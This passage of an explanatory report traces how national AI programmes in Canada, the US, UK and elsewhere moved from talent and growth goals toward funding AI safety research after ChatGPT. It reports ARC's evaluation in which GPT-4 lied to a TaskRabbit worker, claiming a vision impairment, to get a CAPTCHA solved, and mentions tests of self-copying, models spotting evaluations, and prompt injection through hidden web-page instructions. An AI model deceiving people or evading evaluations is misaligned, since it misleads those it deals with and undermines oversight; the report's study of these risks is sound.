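# Rising risks from the most powerful AI systems and why national programmes began to prioritise AI safety research

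## What national AI programmes fund and what counts as safety research

From 2017, governments set up publicly funded national programmes for artificial intelligence (AI) research. Their main aims were to attract scientists, produce good research and build a domestic industry. In late 2022, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made generative AI (AI that produces text, images, code or other content) familiar to the public. Several governments then added AI safety research, which aims to understand, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. Some also founded AI safety institutes, state-backed bodies that test advanced systems or research their risks. Much of this newer work concerns frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose systems among the most capable at a given time.

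### What the money buys

A programme can pay for research posts, project grants, computing power or government laboratories, which serve different purposes. A research post, such as a university chair or a fellowship, supports a scientist for years and mostly lets them choose their own questions. Research posts suit a country that wants to attract or keep talent, since established scientists draw students and collaborators, but they are a poor way to get a specific question answered by a deadline.

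With a project grant, the funder names a problem and pays a team to work on it for a fixed period. The sums need not be large. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about research priorities in AI reliability and security, and counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. Some areas, such as AI supply chain security, scored high on importance but low on tractability. For these, the survey recommends larger and longer investment, which usually only governments make.

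Computing power matters because AI research has become so expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. University researchers often lack the computing power to study training methods as well as company staff can. A shared public computer is unlikely to let them build a frontier system, but it does let them retrain and probe smaller models, or models that a developer has published for download. Some safety questions need less computing power. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) identifies mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a model mean, as a subject academics can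 study without the largest models.

A government laboratory employs its own staff and can keep secrets, which is useful when a test involves asking a model for help with steps in weapons development, or when a company will show an unreleased system only in confidence. However, some public institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research at all.

### How a foundation model gets its abilities

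Most frontier systems are built around a foundation model, which a developer has trained on very broad data and which people can put to many uses. Large language models are one kind. A foundation model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, and no programmer chooses them.

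Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. After a wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. Knowing grammar and facts and being able to follow an argument all help with prediction, so the model learns something of each. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model with examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics. Developers then build models into larger systems. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

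Bigger networks trained on more data make better predictions and perform better on a wide range of tasks, which is why developers have spent so heavily on scale. The computing power used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Five more years of fivefold growth would multiply training compute by $5^5$, or roughly 3,000. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. More recently, developers have improved results considerably by letting models compute for longer before they answer.

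That last change makes it harder to say where the frontier begins. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) uses the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations in training and adds a second way to qualify, based on what a model can do. The addition seems wise because the largest training runs have probably passed $10^{26}$ operations already, and a training total doesn't include the computation done when a model is used.

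Developers, however, have to find out what a model can do after training it. They want accurate and helpful answers, but the training objective rewards predicting the right next word, and the two only partly coincide. Overall performance improves fairly steadily with scale, but particular skills can appear abruptly. For example, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. No one can reliably determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, because the network spreads what it has learned across very many of them.

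Developers and governments rely on capability evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do something that would matter for safety, but these tests can mislead. The questions may have been in a model's training data, which inflates its score. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, so failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so evaluators could miss dangerous abilities. Improving these tests is a research problem that a public programme can fund.

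### Three groups of risk

The report by Bengio and colleagues, published in February 2026, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Criminals have cloned the voices of executives and relatives to persuade victims to transfer money, in some cases millions. In one study, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which draws on incident records up to the end of August 2026, rates the evidence on fraud and cyberattacks as strong and reports that the number of incidents is still rising fast. However, incident records are an uncertain measure of frequency because they depend on victims and journalists reporting incidents.

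Malfunctions are harms from systems that do not behave as intended. For example, lawyers have filed briefs citing precedents that a model had invented. Malfunctions also include loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The report judged that existing systems lacked the abilities for a severe loss of control. It used evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

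Systemic risks come from the use of AI across a society, even when each system works as designed. (The EU AI Act uses the term differently, to mean something closer to large-scale harm from the most capable models.) The clearest example is in the labour market, where early studies found no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

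The groups overlap. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf, follows them instead of the user's instructions. This is both misuse by the attacker and a malfunction of the agent.

### Broad and narrow definitions of safety research

This scheme has no separate categories for racial bias and privacy. The 2025 edition covered both, but for 2026 Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where they thought uncertainty was greatest. They left broader concerns to other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel. Anyone who funds or counts safety research has to make a similar choice about which risks to include.

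Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the broadest definition available, under which a project counts as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on fairness, privacy and explainability (showing why a system produced a given output). The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University also uses a broad definition for its statistics on research papers, counting research that focuses on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real conditions. ETO's definition includes research on explainability and unwanted bias but, unlike Harding and Kirk-Giannini's, excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning.

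The narrow definition of AI safety research covers only work on aligning highly capable systems (making them reliably act as developers and users intend), interpreting them, or securing them against misuse, loss of control and other catastrophic risks. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) uses this definition to classify conference papers and then criticises what it leaves out.

A university team might seek a grant to measure whether a language model judges people more harshly when they write in African American English. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count this as safety research because discrimination is a harm, and ETO would include it under unwanted bias. The scheme that Silva uses gives each paper exactly one main class, and this one would go to AI ethics even if the model were the most capable in the world. If the team instead tested whether the same model gave novices uplift (an improvement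 in their performance) in making a biological weapon, the project would count as safety research under the narrow definition, because the deciding factor here is the kind of harm.

AI safety and AI ethics developed separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces safety research to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned those concerns into technical questions, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its reward. AI ethics grew out of studies that found discrimination in systems already used for face analysis, health care and search.

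A funder can defend the narrow definition as a division of labour, but that works only if someone else pays for the remaining work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that disciplinary boundaries influence research priorities and determine whom policymakers treat as experts, so a project may lose out because of its label rather than its merits. Silva's objection is more political: whoever decides which harms are catastrophic also decides whose harms matter. Under the broad definition, however, a government could report generous spending on safety without having paid for a single test of a frontier system. A count of safety papers also means little unless readers know which definition was used.

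### Why governments pay, and why companies might

The economic case for public funding begins with the fact that firms can benefit from research they did not pay for. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour might cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers, or $20 million in total. A developer that funded it alone would lose $6 million, so each does better by waiting for a rival to pay. Economists call such a method a public good, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) applies the term to safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that exploratory research needs money upfront, and concludes that the market probably supplies too little of it. This conclusion is inferred from the general economics of research rather than from a measured shortfall, but it is the standard argument for public grants.

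Much of the harm also falls on outsiders. When someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images, the developer does not pay for the harm to the victim. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

Developers know what data they used, which safety problems came up during training and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some also run more capable systems internally than any they sell. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that if buyers cannot learn how safe a product is, its maker has a reason to under-invest in safety. Grants do not solve this problem, because they do not give academics access to a company's private information. A government laboratory with negotiated access comes closer. Disclosure rules or liability law might too, though neither is research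 spending, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests compulsory insurance as another way to get safety research paid for.

The counterargument is that developers have good commercial reasons to do this research themselves. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness. Usefulness may be the most persuasive. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between outputs to steer training, began as a safety technique but also made chatbots more helpful, so a firm that wants a better product will pay for it without a subsidy.

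The reply holds much better for some subjects than for others. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about mechanistic interpretability. Three areas had few or no papers, and the companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue them: building systems that are safe by design, deliberately creating small models that misbehave so that researchers can study them, and risks from interactions between AI systems. The count is now more than two years old and excludes research the companies kept private. That private research does not weaken the case for public funding, because a safety method kept inside one company does not protect other companies' users.

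## 2016 to 2022: programmes built for talent and economic growth

### Canada pays for people

In its 2017 budget, the Canadian government committed C$125 million over five years to a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, generally considered the first national AI strategy. Public funding had already helped Canadian universities become leaders in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, but employers elsewhere wanted to hire their researchers. According to an entry in the OECD's policy database, *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2025), Canada had to keep research activity in the country to benefit from it. The Department of Finance Canada, in *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), presented the strategy as part of a plan to create middle-class jobs and attract companies that wanted to invest in AI.

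The sum was small even within that budget. Research Money's *Budget 2017 Innovation Measures* lists C$950 million for "superclusters" (industrial partnerships) and C$1.26 billion for a general innovation fund.

The government gave the job to CIFAR, a non-profit research organisation that had started its first AI programme in 1983. CIFAR worked with three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Each built on what nearby universities already did well. Edmonton, for example, was strong in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In 2018, CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* listed four goals: more researchers and graduates, connected centres of excellence, a national research community, and "thought leadership" on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of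 AI.

Most of the money, C$86.5 million or 69%, was intended for research chairs, according to an evaluation five years later by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department (ISED, 2022). An institute nominated a researcher, CIFAR approved the nomination, and the researcher received five years of funding with wide freedom over what to study. The evaluators examined one institute's spending and found that 42% of chair money went on graduate students' pay and training and 40% on topping up chair holders' salaries. Such top-ups make sense if institutes are competing with technology companies for researchers.

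The fourth goal had its own programme, AI & Society, which ran workshops and published reports. Its budget must have been small, because CIFAR kept only 7% of the strategy's funding to cover the programme, administration and coordination. That was about C$4.6 million of the C$66 million the government had paid by 2021. The reason for the programme was partly commercial. The OECD entry describes public acceptance as important to successful innovation and lists "positive societal reception of AI" as an aim of the spending.

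### How Canada judged success

ISED's evaluation covered April 2016 to March 2021 and compared results with targets that the programme had set.

| Indicator | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active research chairs, 2020–21 | 85 | 105 |
| Partnerships with companies and other bodies | 46 by March 2020 | 202 in 2020–21 |
| International policy consultations by chair holders | 5 by March 2023 | 118 by March 2021 |
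| Media interviews by chair holders | 50 by March 2021 | 465 |
| AI & Society participants reporting exposure to new ideas | 75% | 84% to 89% a year |

Some of these targets were too low to be informative. The institutes had 52 partnerships in 2017–18, their first year, which already exceeded the target for 2020. None of the indicators measured whether AI systems had become more reliable or whether anyone had found a way to make them so. The last indicator came closest, but it measured how participants felt about an event.

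The evidence on talent is better. Of the 105 chair holders in March 2021, Canada had recruited 55 and retained 50. In a survey, 39 of 52 chair holders said they had considered jobs abroad, which suggests that some might have left. The number of students and postdoctoral researchers supervised at the institutes rose from 504 to 1,431 in three years. But the evaluators warned that many of their interviewees ran the programme or received money from it, and only 30% of those surveyed across all of CIFAR's programmes replied.

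Claims about the wider economy are harder to accept. Accenture and CIFAR's *Pan-Canadian AI Strategy Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which assessed CIFAR's own programme, credited the strategy with a flourishing AI industry, citing more than 45 companies that had invested in Canadian AI laboratories since 2017. These included Google DeepMind, which chose Edmonton for its first international laboratory. But DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook all chose Canada in 2017, when the researchers were already there, and CIFAR's accounts for that year show only C$87,000 of federal money for the strategy. The strategy's announcement may still have encouraged the companies.

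In the same assessment, the number of Canadian AI firms rose from 179 in 2014 to 498 in 2017 and 626 in 2019, so growth slowed after the strategy began. The count may exaggerate the slowdown, because start-ups can take a while to appear in the commercial database it draws on, but the figures show no sign of acceleration.

The assessment included a short chapter on responsible AI, mostly about declarations, councils and consultations. In October 2023, CIFAR's *AICan The Impact of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* (2023) still opened by presenting the strategy's success in terms of talent, start-ups and venture capital.

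### The second phase adds commercialisation

Canada was better at producing AI research than at making money from it. The Government of Canada's *Budget 2021* (2021) offered C$443.8 million over ten years for a second phase of the country's AI programme, again citing the potential for firms to grow. When ministers launched this phase in June 2022, the Government of Canada (2022) said its purpose was to connect talent and research with commercialisation and adoption.

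The budget set aside C$185 million for commercialisation. Of this, C$125 million went to the superclusters (by then renamed Global Innovation Clusters) and C$60 million to the three institutes, to help businesses use AI. The budget also provided C$162.2 million to attract and keep academics, C$48 million for CIFAR's research and training programmes, C$40 million for computing power, and C$8.6 million for technical standards.

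The emphasis moved further than the headline total shows, because the parts run for different periods. According to Digital Watch's *Canada to renew AI strategy*, the commercialisation money covered five years and the money for academics covered ten. This works out at C$37 million a year for commercialisation and about C$16 million for academics. In the first phase the government had paid CIFAR an average of C$16.5 million a year for the strategy, so support for academic talent stayed roughly level and nearly all the growth went to other parts of the strategy.

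Commercial results were mixed. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) found strong demand from small companies for the institutes' help. Even so, only 4.7% of Canadian firms had adopted AI by 2024, and US companies dominated purchases of Canadian AI intellectual property. The evaluation also found delays of one to two years in the computing project, partly because so many organisations were involved in its decisions. Meanwhile, large language models had increased demand for computing power.

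Standards were the item most closely related to safety, at 2% of the total. They included a scheme for checking that AI products conform to agreed requirements. Ministers also pointed to a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have made organisations identify and reduce harms from "high-impact" systems but never became law. So the government expected rules and standards to deal with risk, and research money to produce growth. CIFAR added a safety research programme only later (Brooks, 2025, *Looking ahead*).

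### Other governments wanted much the same

The United States published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) five months before Canada announced its strategy. In the plan, the National Science and Technology Council set priorities for federally funded research, which it hoped would improve prosperity, education, quality of life and security. The council brought together the agencies that fund research and wanted them to concentrate on subjects that industry was unlikely to fund, explicitly making the public-goods argument for doing so.

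The Trump administration kept the framework. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with universities, companies and allies, to turn breakthroughs into usable capabilities sooner. Its stated aims were to grow the economy, increase national security and improve quality of life.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council issued in July 2017, called for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United Kingdom negotiated a "sector deal" with industry in 2018 that combined research fellowships and doctoral places with help for business, and followed it with a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. Singapore started a research and training programme called AI Singapore in May 2017. One of its schemes paired researchers with companies that had a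 specific problem to solve.

The sums these governments announced measure very different things:

| Programme | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US research plan, 2016 | US$1.1 billion | Unclassified federal research on AI-related technologies in 2015, before the plan |
| Canadian strategy, 2017 | C$125 million | Five years of chairs, institutes and national activities |
| AI Singapore, 2017 | Up to S$150 million | Five years of research, company projects and training |
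| Chinese plan, 2017 | 1 trillion yuan | Target size of the core AI industry in 2030 |
| UK sector deal, 2018 | Up to £950 million | Money from government, industry and universities, some of it from existing budgets |
| Canadian second phase, 2021 | C$443.8 million | Ten years of research, commercialisation, computing and standards |
| UK strategy, 2021 | £2.3 billion | Government investment in AI since 2014 |

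The Chinese figure is a sales target, and the US figure describes spending that agencies had already chosen to make. The programmes in Canada and Singapore are the most similar, but in 2017, when the two currencies were worth nearly the same, Singapore committed roughly seven times as much per resident.

### Safety had a place in the plans but seldom a budget

Safety does appear in these documents. The fourth of the seven US strategies in 2016 was "Ensure the safety and security of AI systems". Before AI systems came into widespread use, the council wanted assurance that they would operate in a "controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner", and it said this needed more research. The third strategy covered ethical, legal and social questions, and the sixth covered measurement and benchmarks, which evaluators of frontier systems would later need.

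However, the plan did not divide any money among the seven strategies. The 2019 update described an expected overall portfolio and explicitly left specific research agendas to the agencies. A safety researcher in 2017 could cite the fourth strategy in a grant application, but there was no fund with that name.

China's plan called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and for a system to supervise and evaluate it, but its industrial targets were much more detailed. The British sector deal included £9 million, about 1% of the package, for a new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In 2019, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for making companies' automated decisions explainable, transparent and fair.

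Some technical problems did receive funding, especially from the US military. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme on explainable AI, because soldiers and analysts would have to decide when to trust a machine's advice. It paid teams to build systems that gave reasons for their outputs and to test those reasons on users. People preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. In 2019 DARPA announced a second programme, on defending AI against deliberate deception. The same year the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, joined Amazon in offering US$20 million for work on fairness in AI.

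These were serious programmes, and all of them count as safety research under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. They dealt with the systems that existed at the time.

### Narrow systems failed in ways researchers could isolate

Most AI systems in use before 2022 did one job. A bank's model scored loan applications, a hospital's model analysed scans, and a camera's model recognised faces. Each had a known kind of input, a short list of possible outputs and usually a correct answer. A researcher could therefore pick one use, define failure and measure it.

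Bias is the clearest case. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified gender from photographs of faces. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test required no access to the models' weights, and the companies could respond by collecting better data and repeating the test. Privacy research could be just as concrete. For example, researchers could test whether the outputs of a model trained on hospital records revealed that a particular patient's record had been in the training data.

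Robustness research asked whether a system kept working when its input changed. Researchers had found that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier read it as a speed limit. The standard defence, adversarial training, has a compact mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $f_\theta$ a classifier with weights $\theta$. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$ to the image, no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, that makes the classifier's error $L$ as large as possible. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the average worst-case error over the images. Training repeats the two steps many times.

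The method depends on having a correct label and an agreed limit on what an attacker may change. For a road-sign classifier, each sign has a correct label, and a researcher can reasonably choose the limit. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject has neither, because many replies may be acceptable and an attacker can type anything.

Explainability research followed the same pattern. A common technique was to change parts of one input, such as patches of a photograph, and see which changes altered the output. In one demonstration, researchers deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, then used the technique to show that the classifier relied on snow in the background. For a narrow system, a finding like this tells an engineer what to fix.

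US officials thought about risk in a similar way. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council's companion to the research plan, linked fairness to decisions about people, and safety to machines that act in the physical world, such as self-driving cars. It described the main difficulty for safety as moving a system from the laboratory to unpredictable settings, and said AI developers could learn much from engineers of aircraft, bridges and power plants. Canada's AI & Society programme also divided its work by subject, with workshops on medicine, climate change and inequality, and reports on topics such as children and military AI.

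This approach was sensible for the technology of the time and helped people who were already being harmed. It prepared governments less well for a model that could write software, give medical advice and discuss chemistry, because the mistakes such a model might make were not limited to a single application.

### Early warnings carried little weight

Some researchers, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, were already worried about more general systems. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's leading textbook, argued that a very capable machine pursuing a badly specified goal could be dangerous even if it worked exactly as designed. Private donors funded research on these risks, which national programmes hardly covered. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, gave about US$7 million, most of it from Elon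 Musk, to 37 research projects on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

Officials had heard the argument that advanced AI could be dangerous. The safety chapter of the 2016 US plan discusses long-term safety, including systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and calls for research on confining such systems during tests and keeping their goals stable. In 2018, the international advisory committee for Canada's strategy included Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind scientist who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Another member was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, who has long been sceptical of such fears.

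The lack of action was partly due to a forecast in the National Science and Technology Council's companion report, which called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed people's broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years. The Council also concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy, because the right near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified. Those steps were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible and to invest in research on longer-term ones.

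The argument is reasonable for regulation, since rules for machines that don't exist would probably have been bad, but it is weaker for research. If a problem might take decades to solve, a 20-year forecast is a reason to start, and work on today's classifiers helps only as far as its methods carry over to later systems. The council also recommended investing in the longer-term questions, but without a budget for this, agencies had to weigh it against everything else they wanted to do.

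Political incentives also favoured programmes for talent and economic growth. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* quotes an interview in which President Obama said that most people were worrying about losing their jobs to a machine, not about the "singularity", the idea of machines improving themselves beyond human control. A minister could show voters a new institute or a returning scientist, but would have nothing comparable to show for preventing a failure in a system that nobody had built.

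Programme design also mattered. Canada let chair holders choose their own subjects, so they could study general systems, but the programme did not encourage them to. This freedom had a later benefit, as Yoshua Bengio, one of the chair holders, went on to lead the international review of AI safety that governments commissioned in 2023.

Britain's National AI Strategy, published in September 2021, made the strongest statement about long-term risk of any national strategy in this period. It said the government took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) whose aims did not match people's. It asked the Office for AI, a small government unit, to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety and to consider what expertise and research infrastructure the government might need. The strategy included no dedicated research budget for this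 work.

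## November 2022 to October 2023: how generative AI changed governments' reasoning

### One model with no fixed purpose

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, fourteen months after Britain's National AI Strategy acknowledged long-term risks without funding research on them. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model, and added it to ChatGPT for paying customers.

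A narrow system, such as a bank's loan model, usually had a regulator who knew the sector, but GPT-4 had no single purpose. In *GPT-4*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI said it had tested the model on exams written for people without training it specifically for any of them, and reported a score around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated US bar exam. Eric Martínez's 2024 re-analysis put the score below the 69th percentile, which was still remarkable for a model not built to practise law. Officials could not list the model's harms by application, because users chose the applications after its release.

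OpenAI could not work out what GPT-4 would be able to do from its design. It finished training the model in August 2022, then spent more than six months finding out what it could do and trying to make it safer. In GPT-4's technical report, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the model's capabilities and limitations created "significant and novel safety challenges".

Much of what makes such a model useful also makes it dangerous. A road-sign classifier becomes safer as it becomes more accurate, but a model that gets better at chemistry can help a poisoner as well as a student. Developers therefore train models to refuse some requests, but this leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so a user who gets round the refusal can still reach it.

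These models also spread quickly. At a House of Lords hearing in September 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth said that OpenAI's GPT-3 had once been the only model of its size and that there must now be more than 100 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He expected about ten of GPT-4's size by the middle of 2024. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the same hearing that his team had adapted Llama 2, which Meta offered for download, within days of its release. People downloaded the adapted version about 300,000 times in a month. A developer cannot recall those copies if someone later finds a dangerous ability in them.

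### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 found

Some of the most detailed public evidence on these risks came from GPT-4's developer, OpenAI. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, describes tests by more than 50 outside experts in fields including biology, cybersecurity and law. The experts had access to an early version with few safeguards, which gave a better idea of what the model could do if its safeguards failed.

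Testers put the same questions about weapons of mass destruction to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought people without scientific training would gain most, because the model could find and explain public information that was hard to locate. But its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, especially the longer ones, and testers could not get it to design a new biochemical substance. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, which also takes materials and equipment. The tests measured only how much the model helped with desk research, not how likely anyone was to misuse it.

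Cybersecurity specialists who tested GPT-4 also had mixed results. It could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that used them, and existing tools did better at the hardest tasks. GPT-4 was good at drafting deceptive emails if the tester supplied background on the target. OpenAI judged that it could rival human writers of propaganda in many areas, particularly with a human editor.

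Another test concerned loss of control. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could make money, copy itself to other computers and become harder to shut down. Its researchers linked GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself. GPT-4 was ineffective at the task as a whole.

In one exercise that became famous, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was, then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exercise showed that a model could produce a purposeful lie while carrying out a task, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4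 had aims of its own, since ARC had chosen the task and prompted the model to reason out loud.

ARC could not retrain the model for these tasks and did not test the final version, which handled longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI accepted that judging the released model reliably would need further experiments.

The released version refused many requests that the early version had answered, but OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle. Although GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding one kind of invented fact, OpenAI warned that users who found a model reliable on familiar subjects might stop checking its answers on others.

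OpenAI chose the experts itself and acknowledged that its choice probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already focused on. Hogarth told the Lords that the company had made an earnest effort, but used the system card as his example of firms "marking their own homework".

### Warnings from inside the field

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading developer announced a pause. The letter also called for robust public funding of technical safety research. This request attracted less attention but was much easier for a government to meet.

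Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might speed up competition between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect.

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Bengio and LeCun for work on deep learning. He was worried about fake images and text and about lost jobs. He also no longer believed, as he once had, that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In 2016, US officials had relied on a forecast similar to his earlier one when they decided that the prospect of such machines should have little effect on policy.

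On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. It was therefore evidence that many informed people were worried, but not of how large the danger was.

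Other researchers thought the warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the study of face classifiers, replied to the pause letter within days, together with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They pointed to exploited workers, data taken from other people to build products, fake media and power concentrated in a few companies. In their view, talk of powerful future minds obscured the responsibility of the firms causing these harms.

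Some critics also doubted the companies' motives. A warning of extinction makes a product sound powerful, and strict rules can burden small competitors more than large firms. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the Lords hearing that there was a serious danger of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. This suspicion is more plausible for the company heads than for Hinton, who had just quit his job, or for the many academics who signed.

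The two sides were still arguing years later. In Britain, warnings about extreme risks did not take money from work on present harms, because the money for addressing extreme risks came from other sources. Whether they did so in other countries depends on where the money came from there.

### Britain's taskforce changes direction

In March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models. In the same month, it published a white paper on AI regulation that mentioned existential risk only in passing, as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk.

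On 24 April 2023, the UK government announced the funding in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers said they would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. They wanted "sovereign" national capability and wide adoption, and cited a prediction that the technology would raise global GDP by 7% over a decade. A note published the same day by the law firm Akin, *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023), described the aim as developing models to rival ChatGPT.

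This plan already included safety. Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, promised that the taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of AI systems so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to use them. Canada had given a similar reason for its AI & Society programme.

A month later, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the taskforce would now "advance approaches to AI safety". In his *PM London Tech Week speech* on 12 June, Sunak (2023) presented the same £100 million as safety funding and said no other government was dedicating as much. He also announced that the three CEOs' companies had promised early or priority access to their models for research.

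On 18 June, the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first and described it as a key focus for the months before an international summit in the autumn. Hogarth knew the industry well as an investor, and in April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models. When he was appointed, he said that AI safety had been under-resourced even as AI capabilities accelerated.

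In September the taskforce changed its name to the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), described the taskforce's mission as building a research team "that can evaluate risk at the frontier of AI".

| | April 2023 | June 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Foundation Model Taskforce | Foundation Model Taskforce | Frontier AI Taskforce |
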